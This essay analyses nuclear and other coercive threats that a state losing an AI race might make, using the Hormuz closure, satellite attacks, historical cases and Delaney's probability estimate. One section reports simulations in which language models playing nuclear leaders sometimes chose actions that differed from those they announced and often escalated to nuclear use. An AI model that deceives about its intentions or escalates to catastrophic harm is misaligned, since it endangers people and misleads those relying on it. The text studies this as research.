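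Much about the Russian project is uncertain. The German research institute SWP (2025) reports a consensus that Cosmos 2553, the satellite linked to the project, is not a live weapon, although American media have claimed it carries a dummy warhead. Nobody outside Russia seems to know which orbits a real weapon would target. Moscow denied the American reports, according to PISM's *Russia Working on New Space-Based Anti-Satellite Capabilities*. But *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), from the American think tank FPRI, describes serious Russian investment, spurred by the Golden Dome missile shield, in nuclear weapons that could threaten large satellite constellations.

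Russia would also lose satellites, but Fortune (2025) reports that Russia and China are thought to rely less on the same kinds of satellites than the United States does. The difference is probably larger for Russia than for China, which is building big constellations of its own and keeps astronauts on a space station in low orbit. Judged by relative dependence, the threat is more believable from Russia than from China.

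Russia might also have a military reason to carry it out. FPRI says Russian military thinkers expect the Pentagon to use private satellites for reconnaissance and targeting in any conflict. If the United States could use satellites and AI to find Russia's mobile missiles, disabling the satellites could help protect Russia's second strike. A statement that Russia would do so might then be a warning in Schelling's sense. Acting on it would be dangerous, though, because the United States could mistake the loss of its satellites for the start of a nuclear attack.

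Wrecking low orbit would do little to stop an AI programme, because data centres communicate mainly through land and undersea cables. The threat therefore suits the demand "do not use AI against our nuclear forces" much better than the demand "stop training your model".

States can also make less drastic attacks. A jammer does no lasting damage, and its owner can switch it off. Ars Technica's *US Space Command* (2026) describes four Russian satellites that have shadowed American spy satellites and released smaller craft, at least one of which fired an object at high speed. Russia could use weapons like these to attack one satellite at a time. ISS Tracker's *U.S. vulnerable to Russian escalation in space, new report warns* summarises a January 2026 report which found that even a limited set of jammers, cyberattacks and missiles could disrupt services that American forces depend on.

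Physical destruction is harder to contain. In 2021 Russia blew up one of its own old satellites in a test, which left more than 1,500 trackable fragments and forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to take shelter. Fragments at an altitude of a few hundred kilometres fall back within years, but at a thousand kilometres they can stay in orbit for centuries. Supercluster also mentions an unnamed NATO country's intelligence report of a Russian weapon that would release clouds of small particles to destroy Starlink.

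Mike Turner, the American congressman who first warned the public about the Russian project, said a nuclear explosion could make low orbit unusable for as long as a year. Russia could not avoid harming its own satellites or those of China, whose trade it needs.

### The Strait of Hormuz

Iran has tested this kind of threat in the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. According to Time (2026), the strait carries about 27 percent of the world's maritime trade in crude oil and petroleum products, 20 percent of its liquefied natural gas and a third of its seaborne fertiliser.

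Iran had often threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz but had never done it (Czopek and Moore 2025). In late 2011 it backed down after President Obama secretly warned of a severe military response. In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites and Iran's parliament approved a closure, but Iran did not go ahead. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, had said in an interview that closing the strait would be "economic suicide" (Ward 2025). He was inferring that Iran, if defied, would not carry out a threat so damaging to itself, and up to then that prediction had been correct.

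On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air war that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and President Trump called for the fall of Iran's government. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned Trump that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz. Trump told his team that Iran would probably capitulate before doing so, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. Within days Iran was attacking merchant ships with missiles and drones, and traffic through the strait nearly stopped.

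The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026) gives two reasons why this crisis turned out differently. One is that the Iranian regime's survival was now at stake. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, says the Iranians closed the strait because the United States was seeking regime change. The regime therefore had much less to gain by giving in.

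The other reason is that Iran could close the strait, at least at first, without stopping its own oil exports. American planners had expected Iran to lay so many mines that its own tankers could not pass. Instead, Iran used fewer mines and relied on missiles and drones, which it could aim at other countries' ships. Its oil kept moving for weeks and sold at a better price. Rudaw reports that Iranian crude sold for $10 to $15 a barrel below Brent, the international benchmark, before the war, and only $2 or $3 below it during the war.

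Much of the harm fell on countries that had not attacked Iran, because most of the oil that passes through the Strait of Hormuz goes to Asia. Brent peaked at $126 a barrel, and members of the International Energy Agency agreed to release 400 million barrels from their reserves, the most in the agency's history. The chip industry was also affected, because about a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers need, comes through the strait, according to Ynet's *Harsh Hormuz hangover*.

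Iran's worst economic losses probably began on 13 April, when the United States blockaded its ports. More than 90 percent of Iran's trade passes through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Arab News' *How long can Iran’s war-devastated economy defy the Hormuz blockade?* Output from late March to late June was 10.1 percent lower than a year earlier, according to official figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran economy contracts during US war* (2026). Bombing and sanctions account for part of that fall. By July, consumer prices were 87.9 percent higher than a year before, as Axios' *5 ways Iran's economy is wilting under Trump's pressure* (2026) reports.

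Hafezi (2026) reported in *Battered by war, Iran’s rulers wary of more economic pain and unrest* that Iran's leaders worried further hardship would bring people back onto the streets. They persisted despite this risk. A tentative agreement in June briefly lifted the American blockade, but Iran insisted on its right to charge ships for passage, which the United States and six Gulf states rejected. The truce broke down in July after Iran struck several more ships. In August, Iran demanded an end to the blockade and sanctions, and an American military withdrawal from the region, before it would reopen the strait (Fortune, 2026).

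By then Iran's leverage was already shrinking. The US Navy cleared mines, a step that an American official quoted in Axios' *Rubio tells allies U.S. shifting from strikes to sanctions on Iran* (2026) called a watershed in the war. Small tankers began to cross the strait with their tracking systems off and transfer their oil to larger ships outside it. By October, oil flows through the strait had recovered to roughly 82 percent of their pre-war level. Iran responded with more attacks, including 31 that month, the most since the war began, according to ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026). Forty weeks after the war started, neither side had given in.

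Iran's gains are harder to establish. The government survived, but nobody knows whether it would have fallen if it had left the strait open. It obtained a ceasefire in April and a few weeks without a blockade, and Perry World House notes that the United States and Israel have failed to make it negotiate away its nuclear programme. It has not won lasting relief from sanctions or acceptance of its tolls. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Report casts doubt on US economic pressure forcing Iranian concessions* that the Institute of International Finance expects Iran's economy to shrink by 9 percent but doubts that this will force Iran to concede.

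The Iranian case is good evidence that a regime that fears for its survival will carry out a threat that outsiders consider self-destructive, and will keep going when the harm turns out to be severe. It is weaker evidence about an AI ultimatum. Iran acted after a foreign attack had killed its leader, whereas a state losing an AI race would be reacting to something that might happen to it later. Iran also chose an act that it could limit, aim at others and call off, so the case is very little evidence about whether the same regime would do something irreversible.

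U.S. officials asked whether Iran would accept the ruin of its own trade, but did not consider carefully enough whether Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz to others and keep using it. To avoid this mistake, an assessor should look for the version of a threatened act that would do the least harm to the state making the threat.

### Steps and single acts

A trailing state has some gradual options against Taiwan, in low orbit and in the strait, but it cannot adjust the most destructive acts once they have begun.

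| Act | Can the state undo it? | Can it act in steps? | When would the rival feel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking ships in the strait | Mostly, by stopping | Yes | Within days |
| Jamming satellites | Yes | Yes | At once |
| Blockading Taiwan's chip exports | Yes | Yes | Over months, as stocks run down |
| Destroying Taiwan's chip factories | Only over years | Hardly | Over months, with full effect after years |
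| A nuclear explosion in low orbit | No, though orbit might recover in a year or more | No | At once |

A threat is more credible when a state can carry it out in steps. The state loses little by taking the first step, and it can see how its rival reacts before taking the next. It can also offer to stop in return for a concession. A state that has already destroyed the chip factories has nothing left to offer, so a threat to destroy them is no more credible than a plain nuclear ultimatum, unless the destruction itself would help the state in the race.

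The drawback is that the rival has time to adapt. In the earlier example, the leading state lost 2 a week and would hold out for at most 15 weeks before settling. If it found substitutes that cut its losses to 0.5 a week after the tenth week, it could hold out for 30 weeks (10 × 2 + 20 × 0.5 = 30). The regime that could survive losing would endure only 20 weeks, so it would now give in first. The frightened regime would endure 70 weeks, still longer than the leading state.

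Reversible harm is also easy to repeat, which makes a settlement harder to trust. Chatham House's *Iran and the new Persian Gulf equilibrium* (2026) predicts that Iran will never permanently give up the option of closing the strait, now that it has seen how much leverage this brings. Ynet's analysis suggests that importers will spend the coming years building routes and supplies that avoid it. A trailing state might succeed once in using such a threat to slow an AI race, but the threat might be much weaker the next time.

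A blockade of Taiwan would be harder to adapt to than the closure of the strait, because a new chip factory takes years to build, while oil importers could draw on reserves and other suppliers within weeks. The blockade would also take effect slowly, because the leading state could keep training models with the chips it already had. It would put the most pressure on a leading state that expected the race to last several years, and very little on one that expected to win within months.

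## What losing states and regimes have done

Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz even though outsiders had called such a move economic suicide. One case isn't enough to tell how often threatened regimes behave this way. Other evidence comes from political scientists' counts of nuclear threats and their results, and from several past governments that were losing a war, an empire or a technological contest.

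### The statistics on nuclear coercion

Scholars disagree about whether nuclear weapons help a state get what it demands. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) conclude in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, that the weapons do not help. Kroenig (2013) finds in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* that the state with more nuclear weapons has a large advantage in a crisis.

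Sechser and Fuhrmann study 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which at least one state demanded that another give something up or change its behaviour, and threatened force if it refused. Some threats involved several states, so the data contain 242 challenger-target pairs. Nuclear-armed challengers did no better than others, even against rivals with weaker nuclear forces or none. Nina Tannenwald, a reviewer in Trager, Beardsley and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-15*, called the finding that they did worse "stunning".

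Only 50 of the 242 pairs have a nuclear-armed challenger. If about a quarter of such threats succeed, chance alone could move the observed rate by roughly 12 percentage points in either direction. The data are therefore better evidence against a large nuclear advantage than against a small one.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that nuclear weapons suit few of the tasks that coercion requires. They can destroy a city, but they can't occupy a province or free hostages. Using them would also turn much of the world against the attacker, and a state making a demand rarely has its survival at stake. Britain's arsenal did not get Egypt to reopen the Suez Canal in 1956, and China's did not get Vietnam to leave Cambodia in 1979.

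A regime that expects a rival's AI to ruin it might be an exception, because its survival would be at stake. According to Downes and Glaser, the two sceptics accept that nuclear threats could work if the stakes were exceedingly high or the challenger had no adequate conventional means, but they consider such conditions extremely rare. Their statistics are therefore a poor guide to the threats of a regime that really fears for its survival, though they are a good guide to ordinary disputes.

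Kroenig starts from the theory of brinkmanship. A state with more nuclear weapons can do more damage than its rival in a war, so it should be willing to run greater risks. He examined 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, yielding 52 observations of how one state fared against another. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later chapter that also uses 52 observations, reports that states with nuclear superiority were over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

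| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 210 military threats | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states |
| Comparison | Challengers with and without nuclear weapons, and with more or fewer than the target | States with larger and smaller arsenals |
| What counts as success | The target gives in without major fighting | The state achieves its basic goals |
| Result | No advantage | A large advantage for the superior state |

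Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Kroenig takes his crises from a widely used database in which, according to Sechser and Fuhrmann, about 85 percent of the entries contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American planes carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither government had threatened the other. The database also doesn't separate successful threats from successful wars. Many studies count the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, even though Iraq had rejected the ultimatum before the war.

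Both results could be correct. Well-armed states may often achieve their goals in crises for reasons that have little to do with threats. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that crises follow different logics, so it is unsurprising that results depend on which cases researchers choose and how they code them.

Even a large nuclear advantage might not help a leading AI state much. Suppose this advantage halved the harm the state would suffer in a catastrophe, from −1000 to −500. If the state trusted the settlement, its critical risk would rise only from 2.7 to 5 percent, far below the 23 percent for a trailing state that could survive losing.

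Downes and Glaser test explicit nuclear threats as a separate group, which neither of these studies does. They find three plausible successes in ten cases. Two are the American threat against Japan in August 1945 and the Cuban missile crisis. The third came in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over a river island, when hints of a Soviet nuclear strike helped persuade Beijing to negotiate.

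In their account, it matters whether the target expected the threat. A government that expects a nuclear threat and stays in the dispute anyway probably cares a great deal about the outcome. The size of each side's arsenal is then a poor predictor of who will give in, which depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis. A target surprised by the threat has not yet taken the nuclear balance into account, so surprise should help a challenger that can do much more damage than its target can.

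American officials have had years to think about nuclear threats over AI, so an ultimatum might not surprise them. Even if it did, China would gain less than this theory might suggest, because its arsenal is much smaller than America's. China would probably have to convince American officials that it cared more about the AI race than they had assumed.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 despite poor odds because they thought the alternative was slow decline. Their army had been fighting in China since 1937, and most of their oil came from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Washington froze Japan's assets, which cut off the oil. Japan's reserves would last about two years at most. Its naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of American strength in 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944, as new American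 ships entered service.

Nobody was threatening to invade Japan. The government could probably have recovered its oil supply by withdrawing from Indochina and China, but its leaders thought this would reduce Japan to a minor power. In September the chief of the naval staff, Nagano Osami, compared the country to a patient who would slowly decline without an operation that might kill him.

Japan's leaders had plenty of warning that they would probably lose. In August 1941, young officials at a government research institute simulated a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would be defeated. Tojo Hideki, the war minister and soon prime minister, answered that nobody had expected to beat Russia in 1904 either. In December Japan attacked American and British territories, hoping that early victories would lead to a negotiated peace.

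A rational regime can take a gamble like this. In the running example, the frightened regime would fight for a settlement if it had more than a 19 percent chance of winning, while the regime that could survive losing would want at least a 77 percent chance. Japan's leaders made no such calculation, but many of them spoke as if decline were nearly as bad as defeat.

Some American officials did not understand that Japan might attack despite being much weaker. On 27 November 1941, Stanley Hornbeck, a senior State Department adviser on East Asia, offered odds of five to one against war with Japan by mid-December. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor ten days later. Hornbeck knew how much weaker Japan was, and seems to have assumed that its leaders would also see this as a reason to avoid war.

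However, Japan chose an attack that it thought might work, rather than ruining itself to punish the United States. Its decision is strong evidence that a declining state may bomb a rival's data centres or race recklessly, since either might save it, but weaker evidence that such a state would start a general nuclear war after its ultimatum failed.

Japan also kept its plan secret, because the attack depended on surprise. A trailing state that hoped to destroy its rival's AI programme would have the same reason to keep quiet, so the absence of a threat doesn't prove that the rival is safe. A state that announces an attack in detail may be hoping to avoid carrying it out.

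### The Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union is a closer parallel to a state losing an AI race, because it fell behind in technology while holding a vast nuclear arsenal. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, told an American journalist that his country could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, and wondered whether that would require a political one. That same year, President Reagan announced plans for a missile shield, which gave Moscow reason to worry about its nuclear deterrent too.

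Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads. He could have used them to demand limits on American technology or to warn the West away from Eastern Europe. Instead he negotiated arms reductions, let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989, and accepted a united Germany in NATO in 1990. In August 1991 hardliners detained him, cut his link to the nuclear command system and sent tanks into Moscow. They made no nuclear threat, their coup collapsed within three days, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December.

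Several things made restraint easier. The Soviet nuclear arsenal still protected the country from invasion, so falling behind did not expose it to conquest. The decline took years, with no obvious moment for a desperate act. By the end, the main danger to the regime came from its own citizens, and nuclear weapons were useless against Lithuanian nationalists or Russian voters. Many officials also had a future after the regime, like the official in the earlier table who could serve a new government. Communist Party leaders in several Soviet republics became presidents of independent countries.

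South Africa's white minority government built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it handed over power in 1994.

These cases should lower estimates of how often a failing regime uses its worst weapons. But Gorbachev was unusually reluctant to use force, and a different leader might have acted differently. Fear in Moscow had also been harder to manage in the early 1980s, when Soviet intelligence officers were searching for signs of an American first strike. And the United States did not tell Soviet leaders that they would soon be helpless, whereas a state losing an AI race might hear that from its rival's politicians and technology companies.

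### Russia's threats over Ukraine

When Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never experienced. Three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto special alert. His most serious threat came in September, after Ukrainian troops broke through near Kharkiv. He prepared to annex four Ukrainian provinces, promised to defend Russian territory by every available means, and said he was not bluffing.

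The test came six weeks after the annexation, when Russian troops abandoned the city of Kherson, the capital of one of those provinces. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence had put the chance of nuclear use as high as 50 percent if the Russian forces in the south faced collapse. Putin retreated and continued the war by other means, calling up 300,000 reservists and bombing Ukraine's power stations.

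Russia's threats probably helped keep NATO's own forces out of the war in Ukraine. They failed to stop the supply of weapons but may have slowed it. Western tanks reached Ukraine about a year into the war, and American-made F-16 fighters arrived after more than two years. A delay that long would matter a great deal in an AI race, where the American lead may be only six to nine months. Even if the leading state never agreed to stop, a threat could still gain the trailing state the time it needed.

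Russia's repeated warnings lost some of their effect as Ukraine crossed one supposed red line after another. Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed strategic bombers that formed part of Russia's nuclear forces. Russia's published doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons after an attack that would disrupt its ability to retaliate, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

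A threat to retaliate for attacks on its nuclear forces is among the most believable that a trailing state can make, but the drone attack on Russia's bombers shows that even this threat does not deter every attack. The drones left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles untouched, so its ability to launch a second strike was never in doubt. An AI system that located the submarines could threaten that ability.

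The war in Ukraine also does not show what Putin would do if he expected to lose power. Russia's setbacks in 2022 were humiliating, but he still had a large army, a functioning economy and firm control at home. Downes and Glaser consider the dangers of nuclear compellence over Ukraine and Taiwan significant.

### Whether people obey ruinous orders

A ruler who wants to carry out a catastrophic threat depends on people who may have more to live for than he does. In October 1918, after Germany had asked for an armistice, its admirals planned to send the battle fleet against the stronger British navy without telling the civilian government. They wanted to save the navy's honour, and probably its future. Sailors at Wilhelmshaven thought the mission was suicidal. Some crews refused to sail, and stokers put out the boiler fires. The admirals gave up the plan, but the mutiny spread to Kiel and then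 across Germany, and it helped bring down the regime. The Kaiser abdicated on 9 November.

On 19 March 1945 Adolf Hitler ordered the destruction of factories, railways, communications and anything else in Germany that the Allies might use. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told him that the population would need these things to survive. Speer then obtained control over how officials carried out the order, and used it to have plants temporarily disabled instead of demolished. Many managers and local officials needed little persuasion because they expected to live in Germany after the war. Speer later exaggerated his role, and the army still blew up many bridges, but most of German industry escaped demolition.

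A third example is the coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991. Commandos from the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the opposition, and the plotters had few other troops they could trust to do it.

But people sometimes obey such orders. In April 1945 the Japanese battleship *Yamato* set out for Okinawa, though almost nobody expected it to return, and most of its crew of about 3,300 died. In early 1991 Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait set fire to more than 600 oil wells, as Saddam Hussein had threatened. The troops were destroying another country's oil and did not have to live with the damage.

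In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam of the strongest possible response if he used chemical weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Saddam burned the oil fields but did not use chemical weapons. He may have thought that a chemical attack would bring American troops to Baghdad or even a nuclear reply, while burning wells would not. Even a losing ruler may carry out only the destructive acts he thinks he can survive.

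The German naval mutiny of 1918 is an imperfect guide to whether a losing state's forces would obey an order to launch nuclear weapons. A fleet needs thousands of willing sailors, while a nuclear launch needs far fewer people, who are trained to act without debate and can't see the cities they would destroy. But the German sailors disobeyed during a war that had already killed about two million of their countrymen. Officers whose country was at peace would have more to lose by starting a nuclear war over a rival's AI programme, and more time to ask whether the order made sense.

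Doubts about whether the trailing ruler's officers would obey him can change the leading state's decision. If the leading state trusts the settlement, a 3 percent chance that the ruler would order a nuclear attack is enough to make it give in. But if it thinks there is only an even chance that his officers would obey, the risk of an attack falls to 1.5 percent and it does better to keep racing. These doubts matter less for alerts, sabotage and reckless racing, because no one has to accept certain ruin to carry them out.

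### Simulated crises

No historical case combines a nuclear crisis with a fixed date for defeat, but simulations can. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose choice it had changed.

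Nuclear threats mostly failed in the games between models. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and strikes as well as threats, and after 18 percent of those at the level of tactical nuclear use. De-escalation meant only that a model became less aggressive, and no model ever chose even a minimal concession. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games.

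The 25 percent is close to the 30 percent success rate that Downes and Glaser found for real nuclear threats, but the two figures measure different things. A compellent threat succeeds only if the government making it gets what it demanded, whereas an opponent in Payne's games could de-escalate without giving up anything.

Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, because it kept showing restraint and its rivals took advantage. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In one game about regime survival, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the last turn because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly failed to act on its threats. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large tactical nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. All three all-out wars in the tournament happened in games with deadlines, but only one, started by Gemini,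 was deliberate.

If people behave similarly, a leading state should be careful about dismissing a rival that has bluffed before. A trailing regime might let several ultimatums expire without acting, then act when it believed its rival was weeks from superintelligence. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' storylines.

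But the study became famous because newspapers presented it as a sign that AI might start a nuclear war. P. W. Singer, a specialist in technology and warfare, argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that no leader would hand the most important decision of his life to a machine, and that the excitement distracts from more likely dangers. He warns that AI could make people more likely to choose war by intensifying arms races, helping governments deceive each other and themselves, and shortening the time they have to decide.

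That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but it doesn't show whether the games are useful. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but he thinks they could stand in for human leaders in the games if researchers first establish where the models resemble people and where they don't.

The resemblance is doubtful so far. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, both played by AI. The players avoided war, and did so again when one side was given more tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when one side was instructed to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the escalation comes from the objectives a game's designers set, rather than from anything in the models. They can't yet say which difference from Payne's game mattered,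 because they ran each version only a few times and also let players invent moves instead of choosing from a menu.

In NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), human and AI teams each played the US National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. The humans kept raising the stakes and signalling that they were willing to confront China, while the AI team tried to limit the confrontation, which is the reverse of the usual result.

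Human players in crisis games do not have to live with the consequences, so the games may be more useful for exposing misunderstandings than for predicting how often leaders will attack. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation with an American and a Chinese team. The Americans thought they were signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A trailing state that meant to apply mild pressure could be misread in the same way.

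### What the record leaves out

Historians can count a threat only if someone made it and left evidence. Suppose that 100 disputes are heading toward a nuclear threat. In 40 of them, the target senses the danger and gives way before anyone makes an explicit threat. The other 60 produce open threats, of which 15 succeed. The recorded success rate would be 25 percent, even though fear of nuclear war decided 55 of the 100 disputes.

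Other omissions bias the record in the opposite direction. Sechser and Fuhrmann find that leaders frequently decline to use their nuclear arsenals for leverage, even when this may mean political defeat. The threats in the record therefore come from governments that were unusually willing to make them, and a typical government's threat might be less effective. Nobody can say which bias is larger without knowing how many disputes ended quietly on either side.

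A success rate also doesn't show what a rival will do if its threat fails, which is what a leading state most needs to know. Seven of the ten threats that Downes and Glaser count failed, and none of those seven led to a nuclear attack. This is reassuring, but if each of those threats had carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear use, there would still have been a 48 percent chance that none led to an attack. Seven cases are too few to distinguish a risk of zero from a risk well above the 2.7 percent at which the leading state in the example should settle.

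Payne also worries that the long absence of nuclear war may make the norm against using nuclear weapons look stronger than it is, because people can study only the crises that the world survived.

The AI race also differs from earlier contests in what the losers may expect. In earlier contests, the state that came second still had a useful military force. Singer points out that between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched only 59 percent as many capital ships as Britain, yet its fleet later fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland. China deters the United States with about 16 percent as many warheads. Many policymakers seem to think that the loser of an AI race may never catch up. Whether or not they are right, no losing government in the historical record had to act while believing it might never catch up with a rival's technology.

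The closest precedent is probably the American nuclear monopoly after 1945. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the monopoly might last as long as 20 years. Joseph Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, drew on what his spies had stolen, and kept a large army in Europe that could punish America's allies. He even blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before he had nuclear weapons, but he did not threaten a catastrophe to make the United States stop building bombs.

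Stalin could take this approach because the monopoly was less decisive than it looked. For most of the period the United States had too few bombs to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, and it did not try to disarm its rival by force. The Soviet Union took four years to catch up, testing its own bomb in August 1949. A state trailing in a race driven by automated AI research might believe it had only a few months.

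## Combining the judgments into an estimate

A leading state that faces an ultimatum has to comply or refuse, so it eventually has to put its partial answers together. Delaney tried to do this in December 2025 for a race in which the United States leads and China trails. He made three estimates:

- a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone
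- a 60 percent chance that, if so, China will attack the American AI programme and delay it by at least six months
- a 60 percent chance that, if both happen, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war

Multiplying them gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent.

### What the 25 percent covers

An assessor can't compare the 70 percent with the two-thirds threshold in the earlier example. That threshold applies to q, the regime's own estimate of the chance that losing would bring it down, while the 70 percent is a judgment about what Chinese leaders will come to believe. Delaney also counts China as disempowered if it merely stops being a great power, which the Communist Party might survive.

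He puts the chance of an attack no higher than 60 percent because the Chinese government might find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin one, even with strong strategic reasons. Attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. On the American response, he thinks that a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons and that the United States would much prefer to avoid a major war. Washington could also disguise a retreat by saying it had slowed down because of its own worries about safety.

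The product is the chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by six months and the United States then backs down. Delaney describes it more loosely, as the chance that this kind of pressure slows AI development by at least six months. But his second estimate already includes the delay, so on his numbers the chance of a six-month delay is at least 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6), whatever the United States does afterwards.

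The 25 percent estimate excludes failed attacks and cases where the United States gives in before any attack. A leading state that wants to know whether its rival will attack if defied needs a different number, probably a higher one.

The 25 percent is also not the probability of nuclear use. Delaney considers attacks ranging from hacking to nuclear strikes and thinks they become much less likely as they become more severe, but a single estimate of 60 percent covers them all. If nuclear strikes account for one of those 60 percentage points, the chance of a nuclear strike is 0.7 percent (0.7 × 0.01), and if they account for five, it is 3.5 percent. In the running example, a leading state that trusted the settlement has a critical risk of 2.7 percent, so it would refuse at 0.7 percent and give in at 3.5 percent. The 25 percent is compatible with both, so each kind of threat needs its own estimate.

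Delaney points out that China apparently can't launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. An estimate for conventional strikes on data centres therefore has to include some chance that the victim mistakes them for a nuclear attack.

### How far the number moves

Changing one of the three inputs by 20 percentage points moves the result by 7 to 8 points.

| Input | Result if 20 points lower | Result if 20 points higher |
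|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power (70%) | 18% | 32% |
| Chinese attacks cause a six-month delay (60%) | 17% | 34% |
| The United States backs down (60%) | 17% | 34% |
| All three | 8% | 58% |

No single input matters much more than the others. The last row is more worrying because the errors could easily go in the same direction. For example, an analyst who overestimates how seriously governments take superintelligence will probably overestimate both China's alarm and its willingness to attack.

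Delaney treats the three estimates as largely independent, but he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. This link can change the result even if each estimate stays the same. Suppose the United States has a 60 percent chance of yielding, and Chinese intelligence can partly tell whether it would. China carries out a successful attack 80 percent of the time if the United States would yield, and 30 percent of the time if it wouldn't. The overall chance of a successful attack is still 60 percent, but because China now tends to attack when the United States would yield, the final figure rises from 25 to 34 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8).

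Multiplication still gives the right answer if the last input is the chance that the United States would yield *after* China had attacked, which in this example is 80 percent. Using a general impression of American resolve instead could produce an error in either direction. It could overstate the chance of yielding, because an attack on American soil might enrage a public that had cared little about the AI race, and a government that had been ready to compromise might then refuse.

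### Whether giving in would be safe

Estimates like this usually leave out assurance, the promise not to inflict the threatened harm if the target complies. A threat works only if complying is safer for the target than defying it. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) argues that scholars and governments concentrate on making threats believable and neglect assurance. By Pauly's account, American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts, despite American power.

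Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a state takes to make its threat more credible also make its promise of restraint less credible. A stronger state can more easily carry out its threat, but a target that complies can do less to stop it from attacking afterward. A government that rallies angry allies behind an ultimatum may find that they want to attack even if the target complies.

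Sometimes the state loses control of the threat. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the book's concluding chapter, gives the example of Rotterdam in 1940, where a German commander threatened to bomb the city unless it surrendered and had aircraft prepare for the raid. The city surrendered, but his order to cancel the raid arrived too late.

The running example shows how much assurance a leading state would need. Let d be the chance of catastrophe if it refuses, and a the chance if it complies. Refusing is worth 100 − 1100d and complying is worth 70 − 1070a, so it should comply only if

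1100d − 1070a > 30.

If refusing carries a 5 percent risk, complying has to bring the risk below 2.3 percent.

The leading state must also consider the risk that its rival will cheat by continuing to race, overtake it and dictate terms, an outcome the leading state values at −500. Even if complying removed all risk of catastrophe, the leading state would comply only if it put the chance of such cheating below 4.4 percent (25/570). In this example, a small doubt about the settlement can make the leading state refuse even when it fully believes the threat.

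Pauly gives several reasons why a target might expect harm even after complying, and they apply readily to AI. The trailing state may have other demands, perhaps about Taiwan or chip exports, and may keep its missiles on alert until it gets those too. Its hardliners or allies may not accept the bargain. Compliance may also reveal something that alarms the trailing state. If its inspectors found that the leading state's automated research was much further along than it had thought, the trailing state might decide that a pause was no longer enough.

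He also suggests that, as remedies, a trailing state could tie each demand to a separate punishment, show that it controls anyone who might spoil the deal, and tell its rival what it already knows, so that an honest disclosure would bring no surprises. He credits this last step with helping to persuade Libya to give up its weapons programmes in 2003. During the talks, Britain and the United States shared intelligence about Libya's secret purchases, so Muammar Qaddafi had less reason to fear that admitting to them would bring new demands. However, British and American aircraft helped to overthrow him in 2011.

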